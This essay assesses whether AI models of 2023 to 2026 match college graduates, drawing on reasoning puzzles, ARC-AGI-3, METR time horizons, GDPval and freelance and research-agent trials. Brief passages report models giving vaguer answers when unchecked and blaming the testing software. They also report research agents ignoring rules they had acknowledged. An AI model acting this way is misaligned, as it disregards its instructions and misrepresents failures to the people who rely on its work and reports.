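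Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. He pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models down for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. He also argued that models cut long answers short on purpose. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, nearly all their answers were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

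Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them from a revised version of their paper. They replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which is a solvable puzzle. They also reported that models typically made their first mistake in the eight-disk tower around move 40, long before reaching their output limit. This is consistent with Lawsen's own calculation that the limit was high enough for 12 or 13 disks.

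His program test doesn't settle whether the models were reasoning either. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for programming students, and Shojaee and colleagues note that solutions are probably in the training data. A model that writes a solution may be reproducing one from that data.

Independent researchers then repeated parts of the experiment. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that answer length no longer mattered. It still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks. But it solved river puzzles that have a solution with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. The hardest river puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, because very few sequences of moves solve them. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models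 in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model play the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time and see the disks after each move, but this did not help it solve larger puzzles.

A model could fail on long puzzles because small errors add up. If it made each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi in 73 per cent of attempts, an eight-disk one in only 8 per cent, and a ten-disk one almost never. The scores would look like a sudden collapse even though the model was equally accurate on every move.

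*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiment used ten disks with shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves increased, along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Such errors can't easily explain a failure within the 11 moves of the river puzzle, so unfamiliarity may still be the better explanation there.

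The collapse still occurs in newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on unfamiliar problems built from circuits that need more steps as they get deeper. Without tools, both models collapsed on the deepest circuits. When they could write and run code, they solved all ten of the shallower problems and remained much more reliable on the deeper ones.

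Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out tools so that the models' working would show whether they understood, much as a teacher makes students integrate by hand. That is reasonable for studying a model's unaided reasoning but less so for comparing models with graduates. Few people would try to keep hundreds of moves in their heads, and a graduate who wrote a program to do the job would get credit for good sense.

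Researchers can separate recall from reasoning more directly by removing the memory. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) describes experiments in which models were made to forget a well-known algorithm and then asked to invent it again. One small model had lost Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network by always extending the nearest point reached so far. In its third attempt, the model came up with this idea without remembering it, but dismissed it because it resembled a method for a different problem. When no program checked their answers, models tended to give shorter and vaguer ones in later rounds, and some blamed the testing software.

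### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's ARC tests are meant to depend as little as possible on knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning in Hendrycks and colleagues' set of tests, and even GPT-5 scored no more than 18 per cent on the second ARC test. ARC Prize reported that by the end of 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 per cent, at $2.20 a puzzle. A system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent, at $30 a puzzle.

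The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players must try actions, watch what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The game tu93, for example, takes place in a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to learn how to get around, then how fighting works, and then how the patrols move.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and reports that people can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished. Leaving out people who gave up or failed makes this baseline harder to beat.

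In September 2026 ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, from tests that used different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

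| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. At that setting, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably comes from a fuller record of the game so far.

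OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up for official scores so that models from different developers can be compared fairly.

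Each harness suits a different comparison. On the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7 per cent, so these scores are the fair measure of progress between the two models. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 per cent from a different harness, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. The higher score is more appropriate for a comparison with people, because a person playing a game remembers her earlier thoughts. If she lost them after every move and had only her notes, she would probably play worse too.

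At maximum effort on the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when the models eventually won. It now finds that once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

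These results are strong evidence against LeCun's view. They are less decisive on Chollet's definition, because ARC Prize's count begins when the game starts and so leaves out everything Astra learned in training, which may have included many similar games. Astra's training data would take many lifetimes to read, whereas a child who solves a new puzzle in twenty moves has a few years of experience to draw on.

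ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning with Astra's results. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. For example, a graduate asked to find out why a shop is losing customers has no definite point at which the task is finished.

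### Knowledge without discoveries

In 2023 Patel put a different version of the objection to Amodei. He said that models had memorised almost all of human knowledge but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and infer a cure.

Amodei agreed that there had been no big discoveries. He said models showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, and made the connections an ordinary person would make. He thought they weren't yet skilled enough to do more. He mentioned another podcast host who thought their work deserved a B or a B minus, and Amodei expected the grade to improve as developers built larger models. But he admitted that he had no real answer for why models hadn't already gained an advantage from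 knowing so much more than people.

Patel's argument assumes that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised the medical literature would find cures in it. That is a guess, because no such person exists. They might also need a reason to consider the two relevant facts together, out of billions of possible pairs. Still, it would be odd for a model with more knowledge than any doctor to miss what a good doctor would notice, and Amodei's answer explains only part of this.

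Since then, the most striking claims of discovery have come from mathematics. They are also the hardest results to dismiss as recall, because if nobody has published a proof, a model can't have read it. How well other people have confirmed them varies:

| Claim | Who makes it | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scored about 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | OpenAI | The problems have known answers, so a high score shows skill but not discovery |
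| GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks | OpenAI | OpenAI's announcement cites none |
| An unreleased OpenAI model proved the Navier–Stokes problem, about equations for the flow of fluids | OpenAI | Mathematicians were still examining the proof in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath score appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which also claims more generally that the model had helped to solve open problems. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the internal model, which OpenAI considers more capable than Astra, produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra translated it into a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Such a check is strong evidence that the argument has no gaps, but outsiders still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians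 meant.

AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. The warning applies here because people cited the Navier–Stokes announcement as evidence that Astra is AGI, although Astra did not find the proof.

If even one of these proofs of open problems holds up, Patel's 2023 observation is out of date. Amodei's forecast would then have been right in general, though perhaps not about which field would produce discoveries first. He was most hopeful about biology, where discovery depends on knowing many facts, and contrasted it with physics, where someone has to think and come up with a formula. Mathematics is closer to his description of physics.

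A proof of a famous conjecture is still not quite what Patel had in mind, because mathematicians had already stated the problem and knew what would count as a solution. His imaginary reader finds a cure that nobody had asked her to look for. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on Gemini, thought in May 2026 that real breakthroughs were still missing, though he spoke before OpenAI's announcements of July and September.

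### How much of the objection remains

The objection is largely sound for GPT-4-class models. GPT-4's performance at base-10 arithmetic would have been a poor guide to its performance in base 9, and its exam marks call for the same caution. A graduate with those marks would almost certainly have adapted better when the rules changed. GPT-4's improvement with worked examples shows that it had some general ability, but less than its marks suggested.

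The argument that models rely on memorised text is much weaker against the frontier models of late 2026. Astra can't have read the rules of each hidden game beforehand, and no model could have memorised a proof that didn't yet exist. These models are still sensitive to how a problem is presented. Irrelevant passages lowered the scores of nearly all the models in Akimitsu's economics study. Frontier models without tools also still fail at long exact calculations. A graduate has similar weaknesses, though probably not to the same degree in each case.

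Chollet's question about efficiency remains open because no test described here measures how much experience a model gained in training. Someone who only wants a problem solved today may not care how much text the model needed to become good at it. An employer has more reason to care, because a new recruit has to learn how the firm works from a few weeks of examples, and a job that only a few people have done won't have a million documents to train a model on.

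## Doing a graduate's job and learning from it

A firm that hires a graduate gives her a computer, access to its files and colleagues who will answer questions, and expects her to become useful over her first few months. The most demanding reading of the graduate claim is that a model given the same instructions, tools and time would do the work as well as she does. Amodei's 2023 comparison of Claude to an intern was a modest claim of this kind.

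Researchers have far more results on how well a model does an assignment the first time than on whether it gets better at the job.

### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, describes ability at work by a time horizon. This is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in programming and related technical work, and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. Its success rate tends to fall as the human time rises, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and reads the time horizon off it. In a simple form, the curve is

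p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and k determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The chance of success reaches 80 per cent where (t / h)^k equals one quarter. If k is 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of only one hour. An employer would usually care more about the shorter figure, since few would keep a recruit who failed half her assignments. Both figures count the person's hours, and the model may finish in minutes.

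METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's 50 per cent horizon at 3.5 minutes, although GPT-4 passed a bar exam that takes people two days. The results are compatible because much of a bar exam consists of short, separate tasks. Candidates have less than two minutes for each of its 200 multiple-choice questions, and a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the next. In an hour-long programming task, a mistake in the first ten minutes can break all the later work that depends on it.

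| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR tested an early version in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last two figures come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The figures for 2025 are probably a little high, because a METR correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a tester needs both tasks that the model mostly completes and tasks that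 it mostly fails, and the current set has too few that the best models mostly fail.

The speed of progress is uncertain too. METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time closer to four months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the horizon by about 17 and the second by about 8.

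Sixteen hours is two working days, longer than many of a junior programmer's assignments. But the figure is for technical tasks with clear instructions, at a 50% success rate, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over the programmer's job.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a much wider range of work. It covers 44 occupations done mainly at a computer, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished products. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a quotation from a price list. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compare the model's product with the professional's, without being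 told which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie.

The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of these comparisons. GPT-4o, a GPT-4-class model, won 12.5 per cent. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, counting ties, by February 2026. These percentages depend on graders who agree with one another only 71 per cent of the time. Still, the models were compared with people who might supervise a new graduate, so on tasks of this kind the models of early 2026 had probably surpassed such a graduate.

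*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives a very different result. It tests models on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Human evaluators decide whether the model's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

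When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder reported 16.1 per cent for Fable 5.

Better working conditions may account for part of the rise. Brand and Burnham point out that the first models had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The newest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their work. Fable 5 costs more to run, so it had a budget of $150 a project instead of the default $50.

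Most graduates would do badly on the Remote Labor Index too, since few could both design an engagement ring in 3D and arrange a song. A low automation rate shows that models cannot replace the whole range of freelancers, but it doesn't show that they fall short of a graduate working in her own field.

### Why assignments are easier than projects

The choice of model does not explain the wide gap between the two tests. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 per cent of its comparisons on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, but completed 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

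Much of the gap comes from the type of output. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, which models do well, while the freelance projects are mostly visual or audio work. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a good-looking picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures, which an evaluator could see only by opening the file.

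GDPval's instructions also contain the full context of the task, while people at work often have to find out what they should be doing. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of this context by cutting the prompts to 42 per cent of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A new graduate would also struggle without these details, but could ask someone for them.

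A project also fails if any important part of it fails, and so does a professional workflow that involves little design. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 such workflow tasks, GPT-6 Astra has an overall score of 73.1 per cent but passes only 42.6 per cent of the tasks. If the overall score gives credit for partly finished work, as it seems to, Astra does most of the work on a typical task but finishes fewer than half of the tasks. The pass rate matters more to a client who needs a working result.

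Task length predicts model success less well than METR's method might suggest. On GDPval, models win most often on tasks that take people under two hours, and less often as tasks get longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as tasks took people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours, yet they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon is therefore a useful summary of performance on programming, but not on such a varied mix of jobs.

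### Two research projects that agents could not finish

Trouble with pictures or sound can't explain a failure in a project that consists of reading, programming and writing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two such projects to agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves, using tools. The projects' questions came from two unpublished papers that other scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

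Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as he would a conference submission. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. The researchers stepped in only to repair a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

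The agents had trouble deciding what to do. They started with ideas much like the original authors', but dropped them after small tests that could not have shown whether the ideas worked. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that the detector could not exist. Automated reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

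Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model made most of the same mistakes but handled its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues note that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A more lenient reviewer might have scored the papers a point higher, but the written criticisms are too basic to be explained by bias. For example, Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals and concluded that none could work.

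A new graduate couldn't write a NeurIPS paper in six days either, so the rejections count against claims that models can replace researchers more than against the claim that they match graduates. The agents' smaller failures are more relevant to that second claim. Both papers exceeded the page limit, and the agents acknowledged rules about how to use their time and later ignored them. One never used the review that the researchers had bought for it. A manager expects a new graduate to get these things right, or at least to do so after the first reminder.

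### A recruit on the first day

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after training. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't test it, because they give a model one set of instructions and grade one set of results. A graduate's early work may also be poor, but her employer tolerates it because she will improve.

Patel bases his argument on his video editors, who spend months learning what his audience likes, what he likes, and which trade-offs to make between the two. When a model chooses clips from a transcript, he can't help it improve over time as he would a person. He expects this to keep him from handing over a whole job even if models learn to operate every program his editors use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same complaint in an interview quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, comparing work with current AI to having a brilliant,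 very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories fits that description.

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that models might not need to learn as employees do. Training already gives them far broader knowledge than any recruit has. They can also learn within the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. A window of a million tokens holds as much as a person might read in days or weeks, and Amodei said learning from it was like learning on the job, but "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought the two together might be enough for most of what people want from AI. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two.

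Programming is the best case for this reply. A new programmer may need six months to understand a firm's software, but nearly everything she has to learn is in the code, which a model can read before starting. Amodei said that customers' main complaints about Claude Code did not include its lack of experience at their company. Patel replied that coding is unusual because the code serves as a written memory, and he didn't know how many other jobs have one.

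Even in programming, the evidence was mixed. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers, working on software they already knew, felt more productive with AI but got about 20 per cent less done. One possible reason is that they knew things about their projects that the code didn't record. However, the study tested older models. Amodei said the gains at Anthropic were unmistakable, and put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. That gain is real but small compared with the 90 per cent of lines that he said models wrote.

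Written memory also helps only if the model keeps using it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had written instructions and kept a research log, but they still drifted from the instructions over six days. The software condensed earlier material to make room for new text, and the researchers think this made important rules less effective. They also mention an experiment at Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times. The models could write down what they had learned from each game but did not improve. Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a newer model can learn the rules of a simple game while playing it in one sitting, but learning a job requires carrying such lessons over to the next week.

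Video editing is a harder case for Amodei, because the finished videos show what an editor cut but rarely why. He suggested that a model could study Patel's past interviews, the edit history and the online reactions, and could question Patel and his staff. This would recover much of the missing reasoning, but a new human editor would do the same things and then keep learning from each correction. Amodei guessed, at roughly even odds, that within one to three years Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked with him for six months.

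A fair way to answer Patel's question would be to give a model and a newly hired editor the same archive, weekly assignments and comments for six months, then have Patel judge their work without knowing who made it. How quickly each improved would matter as much as the final result. If the model began at seven out of ten and stayed there, that would confirm Patel's objection, even if the editor began at five.

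### Lack of ability or slow adoption

Amodei thinks slow adoption explains part of the gap between what models can do and what they have changed, but Patel thinks this explanation excuses too much. They could settle particular cases by removing the supposed obstacle and seeing whether the model then succeeds.

| Shortfall | What happens without the obstacle | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDFs on GDPval | A prompt telling it to check its files removed them all | Poor instructions |
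| GPT-5 made serious formatting errors in 86 per cent of its slide files | The same prompt reduced this only to 64 per cent | Partly ability |
| Early models had an hour and little software for freelance projects | With more of both, Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only about 4 per cent | Mostly ability |
| Research agents gave up on their best ideas | They already had time and money to spare | Ability |
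| Large firms take months to introduce Claude Code | Individual developers start using it at once | Permissions and slow adoption |
| Models choose Patel's clips only moderately well | He needs nobody's approval, and the task involves only text | Ability, including memory |

Patel's case is useful because he has strong reasons to adopt a model that works. He has tried for years to build such tools for himself, and he needs no legal department's approval to use them. Amodei himself named a lack of skill, not permission, as one obstacle to wider use. He said that models had to become more reliable at operating a computer, although their scores on one test of it had risen from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in a little over a year.

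A firm that doesn't use a model may also have judged it correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task takes if an expert tries a model once, checks the result and does the work herself when it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to check its work, H is the time the expert needs to do the task herself, and w is the chance that the model's work is better than hers. In the sample, H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. With GPT-4o, w was 12.5 per cent and the expected time was about 464 minutes, an hour more than the expert would need alone. With GPT-5, w was 39 per cent and the expected time fell to about 360 minutes. On these averages, a model's work has to be better than the expert's more than about 28 per cent of the time for trying it first to save time. The formula is a rough guide, since it ignores the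 consequences of serious mistakes and assumes that the expert can't repair a nearly good answer. But it shows why a firm that tried a GPT-4-class model on such work may have had good reason to give up on it.

Slow adoption is a better explanation when a model does well in a firm's own trials but the firm still doesn't use it. As evidence that this happens, Amodei says Anthropic's large customers adopt tools such as Claude Code many months later than individual developers do. He also told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous two years. Delays of many months can explain why an economy changes over several years rather than all at once.

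Memory is the hardest shortfall to classify. If a model did an editor's job well once Patel had written down his preferences, the problem would have been missing notes, which other employers could also write. If the model had the notes and still repeated last month's mistakes, it would need to learn in a way that current models do not.

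## How the choice of tasks and of the human changes the verdict

GPT-5.2 matched or beat experienced professionals on most office assignments but failed almost all the freelance projects. A person's verdict on whether it matches a graduate can depend entirely on how much weight they give each result.

Take an invented example. A model scores 1.5 times as high as a graduate on written questions and 0.3 times as high on long projects. If written questions have weight w and projects have the rest, the model's overall score relative to the graduate's is

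1.5w + 0.3(1 − w)

A law school that gives written questions a weight of 0.8 gets 1.26 and concludes that the model is well ahead. A design firm that gives them a weight of 0.3 gets 0.66 and concludes that the model is far behind. The model and the graduate are level when written questions have a weight of about 0.58. Neither is mistaken, because the school and the firm each chose weights that reflect what they want from a graduate.

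The result also depends on the conditions of the test and on which graduate takes it. In the second row of this table, better software doubles the model's score on projects. In the third, a stronger graduate scores 25 per cent higher on written questions than the first graduate.

| Invented case | Written questions | Long projects | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Level when written questions weigh |
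|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.26 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Model with better software | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Stronger graduate | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The result also depends on which of the two is the baseline. Measured against the model, the original graduate scores 0.67 on written questions and 3.33 on projects. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, her average is 1.2, which puts her ahead, although the same data and weights put the model ahead when she is the baseline. This happens because a ratio of 3.33 raises an average by much more than its inverse, 0.3, lowers it. A geometric mean gives the same result with either baseline and puts the model slightly ahead, at 1.09.

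The importance people give to different abilities also changes over time. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, the Georgia Tech psychologist Anna Ivanova observes that knowing many facts was a hallmark of intelligence before encyclopedias and the internet. People now care more about reasoning through new problems. GPT-4 would have made a better impression by the older standard.

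### Two tests that disagreed about GPT-4

In 2023 GPT-4 did far better than ordinary people on one benchmark and far worse on another. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, MMLU, which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, law and medicine. GPT-4 answered 86.4 per cent correctly. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, scored 34.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

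That is a low bar. GPT-3 had already cleared it in 2020 with 43.9 per cent.

The second benchmark, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), has 466 questions of the kind a person might give an assistant. An easy one asks how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a government website. A harder one includes a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard. People typically took 6 minutes on the simplest questions and 17 on the most complex, and got 92 per cent right. GPT-4 got 15 per cent right, even with plug-ins for tasks such as browsing the web. It got no more than 30 per cent of the easiest questions right and none of the hardest.

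GPT-4 could answer an MMLU question by picking one of four options, without looking anything up. GAIA's questions require a series of steps, such as finding a page, reading a table and doing a sum, and a mistake in any of them usually makes the answer wrong. The tools available in 2023 made this harder. Mialon and colleagues had to choose GPT-4's plug-ins by hand for each question, and plug-ins often changed or disappeared from the store. The 15 per cent score therefore reflects GPT-4 working with clumsy tools, though the researchers thought that choosing the plug-ins by hand had, if anything, raised it.

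The two benchmarks also tested different groups of people. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the Mechanical Turk workers only as unspecialised. The people who answered GAIA's questions were paid annotators in the United States, all with at least a bachelor's degree. This makes GAIA's human baseline (the measured score of a stated group of people on the same tasks) unusually relevant to the claim about college graduates.

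The 92 per cent probably overstates those graduates' ability a little. Mialon and colleagues calculated it from the answers annotators gave while checking the questions for ambiguity. When annotators disagreed because a question was unclear, the team repaired or removed it, leaving only 68 per cent of the questions unchanged. This is a sensible way to write a test, but it means the questions most likely to confuse people were gone before the team calculated the human score.

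Both results for GPT-4 are now out of date. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how models compare with human experts, reports that frontier models score above 90 per cent on MMLU. It also reports an estimate that 6.5 per cent of MMLU's questions have errors in the answer key, so even a perfect student might lose marks, and differences between the best models' scores mean little.

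The gap on GAIA had narrowed by the autumn of 2025 but was still wide. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an independent comparison of AI agents, reports scores of 64.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 62.8 per cent for GPT-5 on 165 of the questions. The answers to those questions are public, so contamination may have raised the scores. Models have become much better at using computers in the year since, and the gap has probably narrowed further.

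### Who the graduate is

Many benchmarks compare models with a "non-expert" or an "expert", and a college graduate is neither. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert score for MMLU, 89.8 per cent, by combining the scores of people at the 95th percentile on the various exams that supplied the questions, such as 87 per cent on the American medical licensing exams. Where they had no such figures, they made "an educated guess". Only someone near the top in medicine, law, physics and all the other subjects could be expected to reach that score.

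A real graduate's knowledge is much narrower. If she reached the expert score in five subjects close to her degree and the Mechanical Turk score in the other 52, she would average about 39 per cent. Most graduates would surely do better, since they remember something from school and can rule out silly answers, but they probably could not get near GPT-4's 86.4 per cent without reference books. If the comparison is about breadth of knowledge, GPT-4 was already well ahead of the graduate.

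GPQA, the set of science questions behind some claims of "PhD-level" AI, has more demanding baselines. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field scored 65 per cent, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Scientists from other fields who had web access scored 34 per cent.

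| Benchmark | Non-experts | Their score | Experts | Their score | GPT-4 | Later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Mechanical Turk workers | 34.5% | Nobody; an estimate from exam results | 89.8% | 86.4% | Above 90% |
| GPQA | Scientists from other fields, with web access | 34% | People with or near a PhD in the field | 65%, or 74% after corrections | 39% | 85–88% on the Diamond subset |
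| GAIA | Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree | 92% | – | – | 15% | 64.8% in October 2025 |

GPT-4 beat the non-experts on both MMLU and GPQA. The two groups of non-experts had almost the same score, but MMLU's were online workers and GPQA's were trained scientists with a search engine. A physics graduate would probably score between GPQA's non-experts and its experts on the physics questions, and not far above guessing on the biology questions.

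Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions for which the human baseline is harder to establish. Its makers kept a question only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Those experts would therefore have a perfect score on Diamond, so a fair baseline requires new people. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives 65 per cent for experts on Diamond, which is apparently the figure for the full set. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, put it at about 70 per cent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner gave about 80 per cent for GPQA without naming a subset.

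Romero and colleagues report that the best models score between 85 and 88 per cent, above all of these figures, so the disagreement no longer affects the verdict. For a model scoring 72 per cent, the choice of figure would have determined whether it was reported as better or worse than experts.

Comparing a model with people on a test requires the people to answer the questions. *Have We Reached AGI?* (Akpan, 2024) compares GPT-4's score on MMLU with the 37 per cent of American adults who have a bachelor's degree or higher, and concludes that the model "significantly outperformed" them. But GPT-4's 86.4 per cent is a share of questions, while the 37 per cent is a share of people. If every American adult earned a degree, the human figure would rise to 100 per cent and exceed GPT-4's without anyone taking the test. The paper makes the same mistake with another test, where it subtracts the 12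 per cent of adults who read at the highest level from Claude 3 Opus's score of 96.3 per cent and gives the model a lead of 84.3 points.

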